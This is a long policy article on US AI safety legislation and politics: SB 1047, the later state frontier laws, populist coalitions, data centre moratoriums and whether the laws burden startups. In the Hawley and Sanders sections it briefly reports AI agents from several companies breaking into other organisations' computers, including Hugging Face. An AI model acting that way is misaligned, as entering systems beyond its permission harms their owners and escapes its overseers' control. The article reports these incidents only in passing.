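Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to SB 1047, describes AI safety as a cause funded by three wealthy men: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed crypto exchange. It quotes a Pirate Wires article about the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047. The centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, and supposedly drafted the bill "in all but name".

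Alexander doesn't deny the connection. He says the bill's three co-sponsors supplied much of its detail, and jokes that only one of them "isn't part of our conspiracy". That one is Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that contributed a plan for public computing power. He also says that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, gave up about $20 million in AI company shares after critics accused him of a conflict of interest.

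The donors may explain why the campaign had experts and lobbyists so early, but not why the State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Opponents had wealthy backers too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose article against the bill influenced members of Congress, had founded a company that a16z invested in.

From the New World claimed in 2024 there was "overwhelming opposition" at the national level to laws like SB 1047. Two years later, a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act, which goes further than SB 53.

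### Anthropic and regulatory capture

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that its smaller competitors could not afford. Amodei acknowledges the accusation and replies, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the company has tried to exempt small firms that are unlikely to build frontier models. Some startups dispute that the exemptions protect them in practice. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which is hard to explain if safety laws are so useful to large developers as a barrier to competition. But a rule can help one large company more than another, and OpenAI's later shift toward supporting such laws has also drawn suspicion. An expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its intention.

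Trump's objection conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture. He says strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, while the charge is that they would profit. Both could be true if the companies expect only mild rules.

Charlie Bullock, now senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, suspects something like this. He likes Amodei's five principles but says that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock concludes that the company wants as little democratic oversight as possible. To test this, he proposes writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

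Anthropic helped pass state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which does not fit well with Bullock's account. But those laws were mostly about transparency, and Anthropic already published much of what they required, so its support is weaker evidence than support for a rule that would force it to change.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

People who want to regulate AI also disagree about which harms matter most. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, call the two camps "doomers" and "ethicists". Ethicists work on problems such as surveillance, discrimination and the treatment of data workers. Some think talk of extinction is a trick to distract people from the harm AI companies already do. Some doomers consider present harms trivial compared with a catastrophe.

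Arnold and Toner think both camps should want independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, clearer liability and more technical staff in government. An auditor could check a hiring program for bias or a frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons, although the two jobs need different skills. They warn that technology companies will win in Washington if the camps keep attacking each other.

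Preemption can set the camps against each other even when both behave generously. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act draft would have set federal rules on catastrophic risk while overriding a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Someone worried mainly about pandemics might accept that trade, but an artist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her work would be worse off. Anthropic proposes that Congress preempt state law only on the safety functions that a strong federal law covers, and leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

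After SB 1047's defeat, some of its supporters considered a broader alliance with unions and campaigners against disinformation. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, had already recruited more than a hundred members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. He warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause", and suggested separate bills on audits, transparency and whistleblower protection.

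Alexander was more open to the left. He had expected socialists to treat people like him as stooges for technology companies, and was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered the fight. He thought they had learned from SB 1047 that safety advocates would oppose Silicon Valley. But an alliance with the left could lead to a broader bill, which could lose Republican votes, much as Biden's order had lost Republican support.

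### Keeping support in both parties

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 emphasized Elon Musk's endorsement because nobody could easily dismiss him as an anti-progress Democrat. They also worked with opponents on a fairly worded poll, after an earlier one had described the bill in hostile terms. In the new poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support in both parties.

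Advocates also talked increasingly about terrorism and national security. From the New World describes this as a disguise for a movement that wants to slow AI research. That may sometimes have been true, but Wiener and his co-sponsors told Lovely they had been thinking mainly about catastrophes well short of extinction. Anthropic's proposal also addresses a common conservative worry that officials would use safety powers against companies they dislike. The proposal would limit the power to block models to the four named risks and add protection against political favouritism.

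Sponsors in Congress looked for partners in the other party. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. In September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. Outside Congress, the super PAC network Public First supported candidates from both parties.

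Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats might be wise to align their bills with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices and censorship. He thought they might find it hard to do so and still satisfy their own voters.

A new group called Irreplaceable wants to go further and halt all frontier development. It began its campaign in the first week of December with a budget of at least a million dollars. The group's model is the 1980s campaign to freeze the production of nuclear weapons, and its director expects many more Republicans to join. The nuclear freeze had Republican supporters, including Senator Mark Hatfield, who sponsored a resolution with the Democrat Edward Kennedy. But President Reagan opposed the freeze, and it never became American policy.

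## Populist critics in both parties

Many of the AI industry's opponents are populist politicians and activists who say they defend ordinary people against a wealthy elite. They come from both the Republican right and the Democratic left. Most of them worry about jobs, children and electricity bills, and some also think AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Republican objections

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, objects to AI on almost every ground that populists raise. In a September 2025 speech, he called it a threat to human dignity and said that Americanism and the "transhumanist" revolution could not coexist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. Hawley also fears for workers and children, and thinks families should not pay for the electricity that data centres need. In February 2026, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat,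 introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centres to get their own source of power and publish their current and future use of utilities (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

Hawley also takes catastrophic risk seriously. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He and Blumenthal had already proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems before release. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

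Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts a political podcast, has warned that AI will destroy the entry-level office jobs that people need in their twenties. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Bannon and Sanders, a left-wing senator, attended the same conference on AI in September 2026.

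Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has concentrated on everyday harms. In December 2025 he proposed state laws to give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, stop companies from offering AI as a licensed therapist, and prevent insurers from denying claims based solely on an AI system's output. The laws would also have barred utilities from passing the costs of large data centres on to residents and allowed local governments to refuse to host them. None of the proposals addressed catastrophic risk. DeSantis also insisted that a president could not override state law by executive order.

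Other Republicans defend state authority on principle. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, who wanted states to keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers, and people who campaign for families and child safety.

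Humans First, an activist group with Tea Party roots, wants an "America First AI policy" and organises protests against data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Tea Party figure, and its spokesman, Chris Barron, campaigned for Trump in 2016. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*, conservative outlets have disowned the group, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. Some of its protests drew people carrying anti-Trump signs. Barron replied that Trump's movement had always grown by converting people. He expects Trump to come round to what his voters want, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group's members have no influence at the White House.

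### Sanders and the progressives

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, introduced a data centre moratorium bill in March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. It would freeze the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, calls this an open-ended ban because Congress would have to agree on subjects as different as labour policy, civil rights and the meaning of "safe AI". He has a point, given how little AI legislation Congress has passed.

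Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth AI creates. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund. He also believes that AI could escape human control. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that his office justified the bill, which he wrote with Greg Casar, by pointing to incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers. Sanders closely connects catastrophic risk with concentrated power, and does not want a handful of technology oligarchs to decide the future of humanity.

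Under the bill, a court could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Developers and prosecutors might reasonably disagree about whether a particular model qualifies, which is a serious problem in a criminal law.

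A data centre moratorium would be a crude way to prevent catastrophe. It would limit the supply of computing power, but it would also stop centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Developers could still train dangerous models in the centres they already have or build new ones abroad. A moratorium makes more sense as a response to local complaints about electricity, water and noise.

Surveillance gives the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, a different reason to work with Republicans. Axios reports that he hopes to join libertarians in restricting it, including by closing loopholes that let brokers collect Americans' data from companies. AI raises the stakes of this older dispute because it can search far more data than human analysts could.

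Other Democrats are more cautious than Sanders and Casar. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year pause on data centres. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive who had previously wanted a three-year pause, is pressing her to sign a stronger law. In an Atlantic article quoted in Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026), Rogé Karma writes that Democrats disagree about which problems they need to solve. Some candidates wanted data centres to pay for their own power, others wanted local approval or an end to tax breaks, and a few wanted a full moratorium.

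### Billionaires, startups and China

Populists in both parties suspect that rich people talk about innovation to protect their profits. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Weigel that "the AI industry controls this White House." Toscano blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on his adviser David Sacks, whom he called a representative of Big Tech.

Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in startups, which by a16z's definition places him closer to Little Tech. But a populist who thinks billionaires have too much influence is unlikely to be reassured that this billionaire invests in small companies. When Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps to fund, made Alex Bores its first target, Bores accused its backers of seeking "unbridled control over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment."

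The two sides are partly talking about different things. A law may cost startups more than it costs Google, even if the startups have rich investors. But that argument does not address populists' main complaints, such as rising electricity bills, which affect families regardless of the size of the company renting the data centre.

Distrust of technology companies can also lead people to oppose regulation. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). The regulatory capture argument similarly lets a politician reject safety rules and still sound hostile to big business.

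Josh Vlasto, spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future, answers the populists by asking who should control the development of AI, "The United States or China?" He also portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruists. Sacks warned that turning away from AI investment could cause a recession. But the industry has borrowed some populist themes. The super PAC's nonprofit arm called in advertisements for national standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while helping American companies win.

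Lacalle makes the China argument in more detail. He accepts that the United States is well ahead but thinks how fast each country adds computing power matters more than how much it already has. He says China can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than 12 months, compared with about 24 in the United States, and he expects China's total capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030.

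His own figures weaken the alarm. In the first half of 2026, the United States acquired 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power. American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, and building data centres faster wouldn't solve that. A long national freeze could still waste the American advantage, because new chips need somewhere to run. The argument therefore works better against Sanders's moratorium than against a rule that makes data centres pay for their electricity, and it has little bearing on safety tests.

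Sanders thinks the answer is an agreement with China. He points out that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Each side in such a treaty must be able to check that the other is complying, and it may be harder to tell what a data centre is training than to count missiles.

### How firm is the alliance?

Hawley and Sanders both voted to remove the ten-year bar on state AI laws in the Senate's 99-to-1 vote of July 2025. Agreement was easy because senators could defend states' right to regulate AI without agreeing on what the laws should be.

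Joint bills require more agreement, and Hawley has sponsored several with Democrats:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do, as introduced | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Durbin, Hawley | Let people sue over defective AI products | Harm to users |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require federal tests of advanced AI before release | Catastrophic risk |
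| GUARD Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Keep AI companions away from minors | Children |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (2025) | Hawley, Warner | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Jobs |
| GRID Act (2026) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Make data centres supply their own power | Electricity bills |

Dick Durbin and Mark Warner are senior Democrats who, like Blumenthal, do not belong to Sanders's wing of the party, so the bills are better evidence that a populist Republican can work with mainstream Democrats than that the two populist wings have formed an alliance. The two main bipartisan bills on frontier models in the House, the FRONTIER Act and the bill on shutting systems down, did not come from either wing's best-known leaders. Axios reports that Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on state bills to limit AI surveillance.

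On 11 November 2026 Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres, according to Merino (2026), *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. A spokesman quoted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* said it should last until Congress guarantees taxpayers that their rates will not rise. Sanders would continue his until Congress had also dealt with AI more broadly, so a law on electricity prices alone could satisfy Hawley but not Sanders. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, distinguishes a coalition that wants accountability from one "prepared to halt construction nationally."

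Even a narrow bill on electricity prices has divided the parties. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he said would make technology companies pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. Trump said he would sign it, but Senate Democrats blocked it. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* reports critics' objection that the bill would only require state commissions to hold hearings and consider new standards, which they could then decline to adopt. Murphy called the bill "fakery" from a party that had spent two years trying to stop states from regulating AI.

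At least a dozen Democrats want to restrict or ban data centres on public land, where the Trump administration wants to build more. In November, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on a ban that Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had tried to add to a bipartisan permitting bill, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*. The dispute also divided Democrats. ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who is pushing the permitting bill, faces calls from colleagues to wait for a better deal in January.

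Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Hawley's moratorium therefore puts him at odds with most of his party on the subject where it differs most from the Democrats. The scores combine votes with public statements, so they may partly reflect what members found useful to say in an election year.

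### Republicans after the defeat

Republicans had begun to change their position before they lost. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, describes party leaders in Texas, Michigan and Florida turning against data centres in August. Many candidates promised to pause construction, but Bobic (2026) reported in *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* that Trump's support for the industry undercut them. A member of the Republican National Committee also broke with Trump on the issue.

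Some politicians who turned against data centres late still lost. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted approvals for large data centres but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a formal moratorium. Abbott had spent years inviting the industry to Texas, so voters had reason to doubt him. Mike Rogers backed a moratorium and lost the Senate race in Michigan. Both men were running in a very bad year for Republicans, and might have done worse if they had not changed position.

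Republicans disagree about how much AI contributed to their defeat. A memo from the party's Senate campaign committee, quoted in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*, called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and predicted that politicians everywhere would avoid them if he lost, which he did. But Richard Hudson, who ran the House campaign, blamed petrol and other prices. Hawley himself, in the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans acknowledge voters rejected them* (2026), blamed cuts to rural health care and the neglect of working people. The exit poll cannot settle this, because it combined AI with data centres.

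In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, argues that Republicans should write the White House Accord into law to win the AI issue by 2028. This would make Trump's voluntary terms compulsory and bring the party closer to Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, but it would do nothing about electricity bills.

Free-market conservatives object to Hawley's proposed moratorium. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accuses Republicans of giving up long-term growth for short-term popularity, and blames high electricity bills on politicians who failed to modernise the grid. Hawley also listed the moratorium alongside a demand to defund Planned Parenthood, an abortion provider, which is unlikely to attract Democratic votes.

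The Republican leadership has changed less than the party's populists want. Senate Republicans kept John Thune as leader after Hawley failed to delay the vote, and House Republicans chose Jim Jordan, a Trump ally. On 8 November Trump told *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة التكنولوجيا بعد الانتخابات... نهاية «شهر العسل» أم إعادة تفاوض على النفوذ؟*, a softer position than his talk of a "hoax". But days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, as Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports.

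Vance did not include AI among the four issues he said had decided the election. But on 1 December he warned students in Alabama that AI could create extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026). He asked Congress to protect free speech from AI. In remarks quoted in The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he said that superintelligence would be "just fine" as long as people stayed in control of it.

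## Whether frontier safety laws burden small companies

Legislators in three states passed frontier safety bills between 2024 and 2026, so readers can check Andreessen Horowitz's claim about startups against the text of those bills. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

### Who has to do what

| Measure | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
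|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version (February 2024) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, or of models that perform about as well | Safety determination before training, or else a safety protocol, shutdown capability and yearly certification | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labour, then 30% |
| SB 1047, final version (August 2024, vetoed) | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% |
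| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
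| SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to the RAISE Act, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns, because it has not trained a frontier model. A startup that trains a frontier model but has $500 million or less in revenue has light duties. According to the text in AGORA, it must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. The clause on civil penalties names only large developers.

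The revenue figure covers everything a developer and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year, not just their AI income. A small laboratory that Google controlled would therefore count as large.

New York's legislators first based their test on what a developer had spent on computing. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue test and lower the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes,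 while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. Matt Perault of a16z had recommended the kind of revenue threshold that New York adopted.

Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit, required only of large developers, by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Where California and New York differed, Illinois generally chose the stricter rule, according to DLA Piper (2026). For example, it took its whistleblower protections from California and its higher penalty for repeat violations from New York.

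### How SB 1047 changed

The first version of SB 1047 was much broader. As Scott Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set no minimum training cost. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks.

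The performance test would have covered cheaper models every year. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halved annually, matching a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $3 million in 2029 and about $100,000 in 2034. By then a university department or a determined amateur might have been able to train a covered model.

The California Legislature's April 2024 draft still used a performance test to help determine which models it covered. By 3 July, legislators had replaced that test with a requirement that a covered model use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). At 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the $100 million minimum would have excluded a growing number of models that used more than 10^26 operations.

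Legislators also changed the rules for open models. The February draft required developers to be able to shut down every copy and modified version of their models on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying who. A company that had published its model could not have done this. Developers also had to prevent people from using modified versions to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, unless they had certified beforehand that the original model lacked dangerous capabilities.

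The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both chambers passed in August, limited a developer's shutdown duty to the models and modified versions it controlled. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Cheaper modifications did not make anyone a developer, and a copy that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune did not clearly fit the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative". That was probably a drafting mistake, but it would have made it harder to hold the original developer responsible for what a hobbyist did.

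The final version still discouraged some open releases. A developer could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer's tests had to account for changes people might make after release, including removing safeguards, and those changes are harder to predict for an open model.

One amendment made Wiener's bill worse for startups by removing a clause on pricing. The February version would have required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models and banned anticompetitive conduct in setting those prices. This could have protected a small company from a supplier that gave better terms to a large rival. The final bill kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to widen access to computing power, and SB 53 has a similar plan. Both plans depended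 on legislators for funding.

### The campaign and the veto

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) describes opposition to the bill from Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter against the bill from startup founders. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that developers would be reluctant to build on a model that its creator could switch off. After the amendments, this would have been a problem mainly for startups that rented access to a model, because the shutdown rule would not have applied to those that downloaded a copy and ran it on their own computers.

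Two senior Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also criticised the bill. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements, and wanted legislators to focus on demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Yoshua Bengio replied that the bill was a bare minimum and that it let companies design their own tests. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, also supported it. Some advocates thought the amendments had weakened the bill too much. Legislators had limited enforcement before harm occurred, dropped criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced the "reasonable assurance" required of developers with "reasonable care".

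Collin McCune of a16z later wrote that the bill had passed with "nearly unanimous support". That describes the Senate's first vote, 32 to 1 in May 2024, better than the final votes. About a quarter of the votes cast in each chamber on the final text were against the bill, according to an encyclopedia article on the act.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He worried about the effect on innovation, but agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe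 before acting.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill paid too little attention to small models, which is nearly the opposite of a16z's complaint that it would hurt the people who build them. After asking a group of experts, including Li, for advice, he signed SB 53 a year later. It also covers only models above 10^26 operations, but it leaves out the shutdown rule, the audits and the ban on risky releases. He therefore seems to have cared more about the weight of the duties than the size of the models.

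### Open source and hobbyists

The February version of SB 1047 gives the most support to McCune's charge that the bill meant "banning open source". Its shutdown rule might have amounted to a ban on the most capable open models, because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. A developer could have avoided the rule by certifying that its model was weaker than one already known to be safe, and this exemption would have covered many smaller open models.

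The final version gives the claim much less support. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of summer 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold. Later open models would probably have crossed it. Their developers would then have had to show that they had taken reasonable care, and some might have decided not to publish. McCune could fairly have said that the bill would discourage open releases at the frontier, but "banning" was wrong by the time legislators voted on the final text.

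He added that some versions would have burdened research labs, individual coders and hobbyists as heavily as technology giants. The performance test in the early drafts gives this claim some basis. But few hobbyists in 2024 could have trained a model to match one made with 10^26 operations, and those drafts expressly excluded people who only used a model or built an application on one. Nearly all the main duties also excluded modified models, but the duty to report incidents in the February text did not, so it might have applied to a coder who had modified a covered model. Even then, the burden on hobbyists would have been much lighter than the burden on Google. The $100 million floor later excluded hobbyists almost entirely.

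McCune also described SB 1047's audits as virtually impossible to pass. The bill would have required an outside firm to check a developer's compliance each year, and Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028. An Illinois auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material departures, so compliance need not be perfect. Nobody yet knows how strict auditors will be or what they will charge.

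### What is left of the startup argument

SB 53's thresholds could cover smaller companies over time. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost $25 million in 2028 and about $6 million in 2032. More startups would then count as frontier developers, though they would have only the light duties until they passed $500 million in revenue. SB 53 does not adjust that figure for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost floor. At 3 per cent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money. The state reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

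A startup does not become a frontier developer under California's SB 53 by fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model. Both California and Illinois count the original training run towards the computing power threshold, but SB 53 covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. Illinois's definition probably has the same effect, but it is less explicit.

**Large developers can pass on their compliance costs to customers.** In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Shumaker expects SB 315 to change supplier contracts and the checks companies make before buying AI products. Peltz and Lawrence expect similar effects from the RAISE Act in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* (2025). The effect on prices should be small. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spent $20 million a year on compliance and passed on all of it, its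 prices would rise by 0.2 per cent. A startup that spent $500,000 a year on the developer's model would pay $1,000 more.

Paperwork could cost more than that. A hospital that buys a startup's software might ask which model it uses, what the model's developer has disclosed and who must report an incident. A startup without a lawyer would find these questions harder to answer than Microsoft would. But hospitals and banks ask their suppliers difficult questions anyway, and a published safety report may save a startup some work.

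The three state laws are similar on frontier safety. They share their main thresholds and much of their wording, and a company can meet every deadline for incident reports by meeting the shortest one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them part of an "emerging patchwork", but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) is closer in calling them "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which gives developers a strong reason to adopt one policy for the whole country.

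Other states could still change this. According to DLA Piper, Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent organisations that would verify AI models. Another state might choose a lower threshold. For now, the differences affect almost only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which are the best able to pay for lawyers in three states.

**Other AI laws are broader.** Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced, supports a16z's argument better than any of the frontier safety laws do. It covered companies that developed "high-risk" AI systems and companies that used them for important decisions about people, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. A small landlord who used software to choose tenants could have had duties under it.

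Companies with fewer than 50 employees that used an AI system did not have to write a risk management policy or assess the system's impact, provided they did not train it on their own data. A five-person startup that built a hiring program still had to document it for customers, publish a statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination, and tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination it discovered. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

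Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Critics of the original law had a reasonable complaint about the burden on small developers. That complaint does not apply to SB 53, which regulates different companies for a different purpose, although the two are often listed together as state AI laws.

### A fixed cost with and without an exemption

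Safety laws burden small companies most when compliance costs every company about the same, because that cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law requires a safety plan, staff to carry it out and an audit, which together cost $1 million a year. This figure is made up because nobody has published a reliable estimate for the three state laws.

| Rule | Startup with $2 million in revenue | Developer with $600 million in revenue |
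|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the full duties ($1 million) | 50% | 0.17% |
| Companies at or below $500 million are exempt | 0% | 0.17% |
| Companies at or below $500 million have light duties ($50,000) | 2.5% | 0.17% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the startup half its revenue and the large developer a negligible share. This is the danger a16z describes, and it would be a good reason to oppose a law like the one in the first row. With a full exemption, the startup pays nothing, so the law gives it a slight advantage over its large competitor.

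The bottom row resembles SB 53 only for a startup that trains a frontier model. At 2024 prices, a company with $2 million in revenue would have had to spend $100 million, 50 times its revenue, on a single training run. Another $50,000 would add little to that cost. A startup that never trains such a model belongs in the middle row.

An exemption creates a sudden increase in costs for companies that outgrow it. A developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would face the full $1 million cost, or 0.2 per cent of revenue. In Illinois it would also need its first audit, normally within about a year. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, at 2 per cent, few companies would turn away customers to avoid it. A $5 million threshold would discourage growth more, because the same $1 million would be a fifth of revenue for a company crossing it.

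### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to companies of nearly every size that handle Europeans' personal data. Companies with fewer than 250 employees get some relief from record-keeping, but they lose most of it if they process personal data regularly, as almost any online business does.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most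 of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

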